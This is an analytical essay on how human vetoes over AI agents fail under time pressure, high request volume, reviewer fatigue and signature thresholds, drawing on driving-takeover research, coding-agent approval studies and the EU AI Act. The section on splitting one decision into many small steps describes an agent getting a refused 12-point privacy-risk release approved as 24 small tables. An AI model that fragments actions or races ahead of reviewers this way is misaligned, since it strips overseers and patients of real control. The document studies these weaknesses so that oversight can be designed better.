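Driving researchers have measured *T* in seconds. Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

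The measured takeover time depends partly on which action counts as the end of the takeover. Some researchers measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel, others until she first steers or brakes deliberately. Liang and colleagues use the second definition. Drivers take about the same time to get their hands back on the wheel in different situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex, and it does not show that they are consciously in control. Similarly, a reviewer can open a request and press a button before she understands what the release would do.

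Drivers taking over from an automated car need longer to understand the situation than to react to it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* brings together experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice and most safely with seven. In a separate study, drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. Experiments commonly allow seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still understand the situation poorly after that long.

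In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. The driver is free to use the wheel and pedals at any moment, but a driver who relies on the warning will usually be too late.

Drivers and reviewers can both respond long before they understand a situation. If the principals set the veto window by how fast reviewers can click, it will be too short for an informed refusal. Drivers' response times, measured in seconds, can't be used to calculate how many hours reviewers need, and reviewers have to make judgments that drivers don't, such as whether a table could identify a patient.

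European law tends to assume that overseers have enough time. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, override or reverse their output, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object in *Regulating AI Agents* that this depends on overseers understanding an agent's behaviour in real time and on somebody being able to halt or reverse its actions, both of which are hard to achieve. They also find that the Act puts most of the burden on the wrong party, because providers must design the oversight measures but the organisations that use the system have little duty to implement them. The rules for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

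In the common law of agency, parties like the hospitals and the panel are coprincipals, two or more people who appoint one agent to act for them in the same matter. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines whether the traditional ways of controlling human agents also work for software. One of these, monitoring, becomes expensive when the agent works at superhuman speed and scale. Kolt adds that monitoring, like an audit after the event, identifies problems without preventing them.

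### More requests than anyone can read

If requests came one at a time, a longer window would solve most of this. With 200 a day it does not. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple condition for real review:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items per period, *L* the reviewer's time per item and *C* the reviewer's time available. In the hospital case *V* × *L* is 50 hours a day and *C* is eight, so the coverage ratio, *C*/(*VL*), is 16%, or 32 of the 200 requests.

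If a reviewer takes the requests in order, 168 are left at the end of the first day, which is 42 hours of work. A request that arrives the next morning waits more than five working days, so even a 48-hour window closes before she reaches it. She could skip the requests whose windows have closed, but she would still finish only 32 a day. A longer window would extend the deadline for each request but would not increase the number she can review in a day.

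She could also give every request the same attention, which comes to 2.4 minutes each, or look for the risky ones first. Spending one minute on each of the 200 takes three hours and 20 minutes and leaves time for 18 full reviews, but in so quick a look she will miss the harmless-looking table that identifies patients.

When one of four reviewers misses a request, the other three may miss it too. If each principal picks its 32 requests at random, without consulting the others, about half of all requests get no full review. All four fully review the same request about once every eight working days.

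Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Each principal would need 6.25 full-time reviewers, so the four together would need 25. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage and the staff by a constant number, the workload eventually overtakes the staff. If requests increase by 30% a year, a principal with ten reviewers runs short after 1.8 years, and twenty reviewers would last only 2.6 years longer. Slowing the growth works much better, for example by limiting how many requests each researcher may submit.

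Naito's model concerns fields such as patent applications, where anyone may submit as much as they like, and Naito has not calibrated it against real institutions. The hospitals can control their intake more easily than a patent office can. But an agent that makes requesting data almost effortless will probably attract more requests, and researchers may use their own agents to write them.

When reviewers have too little time for their work, they tend to lower their standards. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less often valid. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, suggests why this can be reasonable. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so as the queue grows, the reviewer in the model needs stronger grounds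 for suspicion before she checks a draft closely. She needs weaker grounds if a missed error does more harm or if checking is better at finding errors.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. They also recommend tracking how long requests wait in the queue and how long reviewers spend on each approval. In the hospital case, the principals would see that reviewers were spending 2.4 minutes on each approval when a full review takes 15, and could notice the problem before a harmful release.

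### One decision in many small steps

Splitting a release into small parts can also get it past a reviewer who reads everything. Suppose the panel refuses any release that raises the chance of identifying a patient by more than one percentage point. A researcher wants data that would raise it by 12 points, which the panel would refuse. The agent instead supplies the same data as 24 small tables over several weeks. Each table adds half a point, so the panel approves them all and allows the full 12-point increase. Reviewing the tables takes six hours, compared with 15 minutes for the single request.

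Agents routinely break a goal into steps, so a veto can weaken without anyone planning it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe streams of "micro-actions" that individually have low stakes but may have severe combined effects. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She saves no time if she approves every message, but if she only checks the overall pattern occasionally, she may discover a harm after it has happened. *Delegation Without Living Governance* gives a similar example of a chief executive who sets a strategy that an AI system carries out through thousands of small decisions. It concludes that the executive's authority becomes "nominal" if nobody reviews those decisions.

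The panel could keep a running total for each researcher, which would expose the 24 tables. This would be hard because the risks do not simply add up. For example, one table might count 12 patients with a rare disease in a town, and another might count 11 in the same town with one street left out. Neither table identifies anybody, but together they show that exactly one of the patients lives on that street.

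When a decision is split into pieces, the reviewer has to know the earlier pieces to judge the next one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what an approver needs to keep in mind at each decision, including the agent's goals, its plan, its current state and its earlier actions. They argue that agents produce this material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that current interfaces are not built to help. Splitting a decision therefore makes each piece take longer to understand while making it look less important.

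### When later work builds on the action

An agent rarely stops after one step. After giving a researcher access to the records, it may link the records to other datasets, run the analysis and send the results to three more teams. The panel can still have the access closed, but by then that means throwing away other people's work.

Suppose a release harms the panel by 8, and each hour of later work adds 3 to what the hospitals would lose if the panel stopped the release. After two hours and 40 minutes, stopping the release does more harm than it prevents. A panel that takes two hours on average to answer will miss that point in 26% of cases. If the agent works ten times as fast, the later work adds 30 an hour, the point comes after 16 minutes, and the panel misses it in 88% of cases.

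The panel can still refuse, but its reviewer would now have to tell three hospitals to discard more than the patients stand to lose, and many reviewers would not refuse. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer's capability from the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on such things as effort, delay, and harm to budgets and reputations. A reviewer can have all the skills and permissions she needs and still find that intervening is no longer feasible.

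An incident collected by Wang and colleagues shows how quickly software spreads such a commitment. A coding agent inverted the logic of a login check, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the publishing process caught the mistake. More than 170 applications went out with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a way to limit this. While an action waits for a person's decision, the software suspends only the later steps that use the action's output, and the agent carries on with everything else. After the decision, the software checks the suspended steps against current conditions before running them. In the hospital case, the agent could go on preparing other requests but could not analyse the disputed records. This keeps refusal easy and slows the work only modestly. However, the software can suspend only the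 steps it can trace. It cannot suspend a decision that someone makes in expectation of the release, such as when a researcher hires an assistant because she expects the data.

### Slow principals lose more

So far all four principals have answered after two hours on average, but a patients' panel may well take longer. Its members could be volunteers who meet in the evenings and want to ask other patients before they decide. If the panel takes 24 hours on average and the hospitals still take two, a ten-hour window gives

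- each hospital a chance of 1 − e^(−10/2), or 99%, of answering in time
- the panel a chance of 1 − e^(−10/24), or 34%.

The panel can answer in 86% of cases when the window is 48 hours, but in only 8% when it is two hours. A hospital can answer in 63% of cases within two hours. The gap between them is widest at about five and a half hours, when the panel can answer in 20% of cases and a hospital in 93%. A window of that length could look quite safe to the hospitals because they would seldom miss it.

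If each principal objects to ten releases a day, the ten-hour window allows a hospital to stop nearly all of its ten, while the panel can stop three or four. Power has shifted to the principals who answer fastest, even though the charter still gives them all identical vetoes.

The panel's bargaining position also weakens. In the earlier example of a release worth 5 to each hospital, the hospitals could pay the panel up to 15 for its consent and be no worse off. Now they can submit the request and wait, with a two-in-three chance that the panel will not answer within ten hours. Their odds are probably better still if they submit it on a Friday evening. This could happen even if the hospitals act in good faith. They might ask for a shorter window because researchers complain about delays, and the panel would lose most of its veto as a result.

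Gardhouse and colleagues warn that people who lack the resources or skills to use AI agents may miss out on the gains from them. Money could similarly widen the gap between principals in how well they can use their vetoes, since a large hospital can pay for a night shift, or for software that sorts its requests, more easily than a volunteer panel can.

### Where the model is too simple

The exponential distribution allows answers after almost no time, so it has 8% of them arriving within ten minutes, too soon for a full 15-minute review. A better version adds a fixed 15 minutes to an exponential wait that averages an hour and three quarters. The overall average is still two hours and the chance of meeting a two-hour window is still 63%, but the chance of an informed answer within ten minutes falls to zero. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of an informed answer in the short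 windows where a fast pipeline would operate.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally available at every hour. Reviewers who work eight hours a day will not see a request that arrives at six in the evening until the next morning, and a ten-hour window closes at four in the morning. Nights and holidays affect all the principals at once, so their answer times are not independent. If all four always took equally long to answer, they could all meet a two-hour window in 63% of cases, compared with 16% in the table. The true figure is probably between the two.

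The average response time doesn't show how slow the slowest answers are. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are usually skewed because a minority of drivers need much longer than the mean, and that a time limit based on the mean leaves these drivers in danger. The exponential distribution has some of this skew, but real reviewers' response times may have more. The delays may also fall on the requests that matter most, since difficult requests are presumably the ones a principal is most likely to refuse. If a difficult request takes six hours on average, the chance of an answer within two hours is 28% under the exponential distribution.

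Finally, the model holds *V*, *L* and *W* fixed, but the people who run an agent keep changing the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term control lag for when important changes to a system come faster than people can assess them and adapt the safeguards. This lag does not make failure certain, because the operators can hold back a change until the safeguards are ready. If they do not, a review arrangement the principals negotiated for 200 requests a day may still be in force when the agent handles 400, and each reviewer will then cover 8% of them.

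## What people do with a veto when requests come fast

A veto works only if the reviewer refuses the requests she would object to after reading them carefully. In the calculations so far, any answer that arrives in time counts as a working veto, but people who face a long stream of requests often approve them without reading them carefully. The best measurements of this come from coding agents, which many programmers supervise by approving or refusing one command at a time.

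### One dangerous command in a long session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how people use this veto. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command never ran.

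Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals also fell during sessions, from about 17% of testers when the command came early to about 5% when they had answered 50 or more prompts.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most prompts are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If ten prompts in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. A more informative comparison is with plans, which users reject 39% of the time when Claude Code presents them for approval. Users may often reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger, but they evidently read plans and have opinions about them.

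Many users have given up their veto altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A user working alone does this at her own risk. In the hospital case, a principal could waive its own veto this way, but the software must not let it waive the other three principals' vetoes.

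The tester study has several weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify making the classifier the default, so the company had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the planted prompt appeared. If it did not, some of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, so even more people would probably approve the harmless-looking table that identifies patients.

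### When harmful requests are common

People did much better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and the 34 participants who ruled on every action blocked 60% of these. They judged the actions differently, with 88% approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approving a public post that the user was travelling.

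In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the harmful requests.

| Experiment | Harmful requests | Share refused |
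|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in a session | One per session | About 17% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, a decision on every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The experiments used different people and tasks, so the table can't show what caused the differences in refusal rates. But the two with high refusal rates were short, and in both a harmful request turned up every two or three prompts. Hossain and colleagues themselves warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. A hospital reviewer who faces 200 mostly harmless requests a day is much closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

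Programmers report similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026). Of the respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported, so actual habits are probably worse.

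Neither reviewing code carefully nor knowing the dangers seems to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed an agent's code still often approved some of its actions without a close look. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to account for because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

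### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs down with use, a harmless request that goes to a reviewer makes her worse at catching a harmful one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model on this idea. A program called a guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the guard escalates the rest, which means that it sends them to a person. After *ℓ* escalations, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

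*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is her capacity. She catches everything up to the *C*th request. Each further request then costs her two percentage points, until she reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches 60% of the dangers at the 45th request and only 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan labelled 83 of 125 coding actions as needing approval or a block, then applied the formula to all 125. A language model scored the less clear cases. The share of dangerous actions that get through is smallest at a threshold between the extremes, because a high threshold leaves some unreviewed and a low one tires the reviewer, who then lets some through.

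| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if everything goes to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The last few escalations do harm because each one makes the reviewer less likely to catch later dangerous requests. Suppose her reliability has fallen to 60% and ten more dangerous requests will reach her before it falls to its lowest level. One extra request lowers her chance of catching each of the ten by two percentage points, so she catches 0.2 fewer on average. If the extra request is dangerous with probability *p*, reviewing it adds 0.6*p* catches on average, so it is worth sending only if *p* is above one third.

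Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says that the peak below full escalation follows from that assumption. The model also greatly overstates the reviewer's reliability. Its reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of prompts early in a session, which is below the lowest reliability the model allows. The testers' decline still gives a similar trade-off. If their refusal rate fell steadily by 12 points over 50 prompts, each prompt lowered it by 0.24 points. At a reliability of 11%, with ten dangerous requests to come, an extra request would be worth sending to the reviewer only if it had more than about a 22% chance of being dangerous. Very few of the hospitals' requests are likely to be that risky.

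However, a veto holder has no chance to refuse the requests that the guard lets through. It also matters whose idea of risk the guard applies. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The three sets of labels agreed at 0.52, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If the four principals shared one guard that applied the hospitals' idea of risk, it could clear the releases that the patients' panel wants to refuse.

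### Losing the skill to refuse

A tired reviewer can recover after a break, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents also harms reviewers more slowly, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more of a task a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able she is to step in when the machine fails.

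A hospital reviewer could lose her skill in this way without noticing. Before the hospital used the agent, she worked out for herself which records could identify a patient. Now the agent attaches a risk summary to each request, and she checks only whether it looks sensible. After two years she may no longer be able to do the analysis herself, and a newly hired colleague may never have learned it. Both would then rely on the agent's summaries to decide which requests to refuse.

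Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may make this worse by counting approvals as successes when they train or evaluate an agent. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could favour such summaries and give reviewers even less reason to think.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from reviewing an agent's requests. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' self-reports, and call for research on the effect in real deployments.

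Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a plan is already running. They also think that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their reply shows that authorising an agent's actions is harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that practice won't help.

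Others argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Critics partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely read them closely, and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. A final view is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Critics answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that an agent with several users may have to act on conflicting needs. Because of that conflict, users still need vetoes even if the agent means well.

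Several of their remedies would suit the four principals. Reviewers could take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. They could also write down their own view before they see the agent's. A principal could test its reviewers by planting requests they ought to refuse, much as Anthropic did. If a hospital planted 20 in a month and its reviewer caught three, her catch rate would probably lie between 3% and 38%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the veto is weak. Reviewing all 20 in full would take her five hours. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it for other purposes, and that people may learn to work in ways that score well.

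### Whether more reviewers help

One refusal blocks a release, so four principals stop a harmful request if at least one of them catches it. If each catches it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

| Each reviewer catches | Four independent reviewers catch | Four reviewers who miss the same things catch |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 53% | 17% |
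| 5% | 19% | 5% |

Real reviewers probably fall between the two columns on the right, because some requests are hard for everybody. Suppose half of the harmful requests are impossible to spot and each of four reviewers catches 34% of the others. Each still catches 17% overall, but together they catch 41% instead of 53%, even if they never speak. Mistaken refusals also add up. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, the four together block 11%.

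The extra reviewers don't help when only the panel objects, because it is then back to a single reviewer, who catches 17% or 5%.

Experiments on flight crews give reason to doubt that a second person helps. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka studied automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In the first experiment, students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit. Students with an aid that announced most events missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

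A second experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. The aid now failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Although everyone knew the gauges were always right, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the result in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* in 2000.

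The pairs were not independent, however. They watched the same display, only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Four principals in separate offices, each with the authority to refuse, should do better. They lose this advantage if they all read the same summary from the agent, because one mistake in it can mislead all four. The fourth principal may also be less careful if she sees that the other three have approved, so the software should hide their answers until she has given hers.

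Skitka's second experiment also tested some simple remedies. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the display. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

People may also try less hard when others share the job. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure.

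Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on the numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force's peak effectiveness is much higher than in Sagan's version, and the force never collapses. Bunn adds that no public data show which curve is right, and suggests collecting some from mock attacks.

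With the milder kind of shirking, reviewers who would each catch 17% of harmful requests alone would each catch about 10% in a group of four, and the group would catch 36%. The group would do worse than a single reviewer only if shirking cut each person's catch rate below about 4.6%. Extra reviewers are likely to help, provided they do not all miss the same things. But even four fully independent reviewers would let through almost half of the harmful requests at the early-session catch rate, and about four fifths at the late-session rate.

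### Fewer, larger and better explained decisions

Explaining a request better helps each reviewer more. Hossain and colleagues compared the ordinary prompt with a screen that quoted the user's original restriction and showed the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps. Volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests with the ordinary prompt and 24% with the screen. Most of the improvement came from the information itself, since volunteers who saw the same facts in a chronological log approved 33%. The further drop from 33% to 24% could be chance.

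With the better explanations, approvals of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%, and the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. A reviewer with fixed hours can therefore handle only about half as many of these requests, so reviewers who get better explanations must also be given fewer decisions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed too little, for example by naming a script but not what the script would do. Zhong and colleagues propose that agents prepare changes without making them final, so that the user can review them in one batch. In their tests, this reduced interruptions without reducing the agents'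 success on routine tasks, although fewer interruptions do not prove that people catch more harm.

The hospitals could group requests by research project. If the 200 daily requests came from 25 projects, each reviewer would have 19 minutes per project instead of 2.4 minutes per request. She would check who is asking and why once for every eight requests. The 24 small tables would also be easier to spot if the screen included those from earlier weeks.

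Larger decisions also cause problems. More than half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed found large code changes hard to review, and 19 minutes is little time for eight unrelated requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests both with and without the combined statement that Hossain and colleagues tested. And if the panel can only accept or refuse a whole project, it will be under pressure to approve a bad table along with the good work. The panel's reviewer should see the eight requests together but be able to refuse any one of them.

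## Joint signatures and quorums

Before the agent was introduced, the data manager copied records only after she had all four signatures. Software can enforce the same rule in milliseconds. If a reviewer never opens a request, this rule blocks the release, whereas an agent that proceeds unless someone objects would send the records. The principals could require fewer signatures to speed up the process, but a single refusal would then no longer block a release.

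### Counting signatures

Threshold approval, or *t*-of-*n*, is a rule that lets an action proceed once *t* of *n* named parties have signed. In the hospital case it would work like this:

1. The agent writes a proposal that names the records, the researcher and the form of release.
2. The software sends the proposal to all four principals. Each can sign it with a secret key that nobody else holds.
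3. A program outside the agent checks the signatures and counts them.
4. When the count reaches *t*, the program releases the records.

The program counts only signatures, so a refusal has no force of its own. Principals block a release by leaving too few others to sign it. If *b* of them refuse, *n* − *b* can still sign, and the release fails only when *n* − *b* is smaller than *t*. Blocking therefore takes

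*n* − *t* + 1

refusals. This equals one only when *t* = *n*, so unanimity is the only threshold that gives every party a veto. Under a 2-of-5 rule, four of the five parties must withhold their signatures. Under 3-of-4, the patients' panel would need a hospital to refuse with it. The number of parties needed to approve and the number needed to block always add up to *n* + 1, so anything that makes a proposal easier to pass also makes it harder to stop.

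The rule can also require a particular signer. If a release needs the panel and any two hospitals, the panel has a veto and no single hospital does. This arrangement may suit principals who bear very different risks, but the hospitals would have to give up a right their charter now grants them.

Unanimity is more fragile than a lower threshold. A 2-of-5 rule still works when three parties are on holiday or have lost their keys. Under a 4-of-4 rule, one lost key stops every release until the principals replace it, so they need a way to replace it without the missing signature. That procedure needs as much protection as the releases do, since anyone who can issue a new key for the panel can sign as the panel.

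### How long the signatures take

Suppose *n* principals all approve, independently, after exponential waits that average *m*. Any of the *n* can supply the first signature, so it arrives after *m*/*n* on average. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that however long the others have already taken, each still needs another *m* on average. The second signature therefore takes a further *m*/(*n* − 1), the third a further *m*/(*n* − 2), and so on. On average the *t*-th signature arrives after

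*m*(1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *t* + 1)).

For five parties this gives:

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20*m* |
| 2 | 4 | 0.45*m* |
| 3 | 3 | 0.78*m* |
| 4 | 2 | 1.28*m* |
| 5 | 1 | 2.28*m* |

With five signers, getting all five signatures takes about five times as long as getting any two, and the last signature alone accounts for 44% of the wait for all five. For the four principals, who answer after two hours on average, getting all four signatures takes 4.2 hours and getting any three takes 2.2 hours.

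The gap is much wider if the panel takes 24 hours on average and the hospitals still take two. All four signatures then take 24.4 hours, while any three take 3.4. Most of that saving comes from not waiting for the panel, which is the last to answer in 86% of requests. Under 3-of-4, those releases would go out before it answered. Requiring the panel and any two hospitals takes 24.1 hours, so removing all three hospitals' vetoes saves almost no time.

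These waits exclude any backlog, and 200 requests a day will create one. Four reviewers who each complete 32 full reviews a day can produce 128 well-founded signatures. That is enough for 32 releases if each needs four signatures, or 64 if each needs two. With four signatures, reaching 32 releases requires all four reviewers to work through the requests in the same order, because reviewers who pick at random will almost never all choose the same request.

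The other 168 requests would wait. That is much better for the panel than having them go out unread, but researchers will complain, and a reviewer can clear the backlog in minutes by signing without reading. Joint signatures stop a request from going out when a principal hasn't responded, but they don't ensure that the principal's reviewer reads it before signing.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

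Each extra signature a rule requires will stop some harmful proposals and some good ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) works out the simplest case, with two reviewers who each approve a proposal with probability *p*. If both must approve, the proposal passes with probability *p*². If one approval is enough, it passes with probability *p*(2 − *p*). With reviewers who approve 95% of good proposals and 40% of harmful ones, requiring both approvals passes 90% of the good proposals and 16% of the harmful ones. Requiring only one passes nearly all of the good proposals and 64% of the harmful ones.

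Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend this to committees of any size. If the members judge independently, the chance that at least *t* of *n* approve is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *pʲ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *t* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. Under unanimity the sum shrinks to *pⁿ*. If each of five signers wrongly refuses 5% of good proposals, all five approve 0.95⁵, or 77%, of them. A fairly small error by each signer therefore costs the group almost a quarter of its good proposals.

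The next table adds two kinds of signer. Attentive signers approve 40% of harmful proposals, about the rate in Yan's short experiment. Inattentive signers approve 83%, about the rate among Anthropic's testers early in a session. Both kinds refuse 5% of good proposals.

| Signatures required out of five | Good proposals that pass | Harmful ones that pass attentive signers | Harmful ones that pass inattentive signers |
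|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 66% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 32% | 96% |
| 4 | 98% | 9% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 1% | 39% |

A single inattentive reviewer would let through 83% of harmful proposals. A 2-of-5 council of such reviewers would do worse, because a harmful proposal passes if any two of them miss the harm. Even a 4-of-5 council barely improves on the lone reviewer. When the threshold is low, adding members makes harmful proposals more likely to pass, though people who set up a council of five may well think of each member as a safeguard.

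Sah and Stiglitz also show when unanimity is the best threshold. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a member approves a good proposal, *p*₂ the chance that she approves a harmful one, and *β* the total expected harm from the harmful proposals divided by the total expected benefit from the good ones, if all of them went ahead. Unanimity is best when

*β* ≥ ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂)) × (*p*₁/*p*₂)ⁿ⁻¹.

For the attentive signers, the right-hand side is 2.65. If one proposal in 20 is harmful, unanimity is worthwhile when the damage from a harmful release is at least 50 times the benefit of a good one. For the inattentive signers, the right-hand side is 0.50, which lowers that threshold to about ten times. Careless reviewing therefore strengthens the case for unanimity, as long as signers still refuse harmful proposals more often than harmless ones.

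This theory only partly fits the four principals. Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, and their model counts refusing a profitable project as an error. The panel, however, has a veto so that it can refuse a release that would help the hospitals and hurt patients, and such a refusal may not be an error. The 77% figure is a fair estimate of the loss from honest mistakes under unanimity, but it is not a basis for deciding who should hold a veto.

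The model is more useful for choosing the order of signing. Sah and Stiglitz compare a committee, whose members all review at once, with a chain, in which each reviewer sees only what the previous one approved. A chain saves work because a refused request goes no further. With four reviewers who each approve 95% of requests, the average request needs 3.7 reviews instead of four, which saves 7%. But the waits add up, so four signatures take eight hours instead of 4.2. Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that the cost of delay is largest for chains and smallest for committees. Where most requests are harmless, a fast pipeline should collect its signatures in parallel.

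### A legal minimum of two

European law requires joint approval for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight, bars organisations from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those fields can do great harm.

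The rule is not yet in force. A 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed its application to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, links the postponement of the high-risk rules partly to delays in writing the technical standards that companies need to comply.

Whether a checker has a veto depends on how many checkers the office has. If there are exactly two, each can block an identification by declining to confirm it. If there are five, a manager could take a doubtful match from one checker to the next until two confirm it, and the paragraph doesn't cover what should happen when checkers disagree. The word "separately" gives the person on the camera more protection, because it rules out a second checker who simply countersigns the first one's conclusion. However, both checkers may work for the same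 organisation, so requiring two reviewers doesn't necessarily add another principal.

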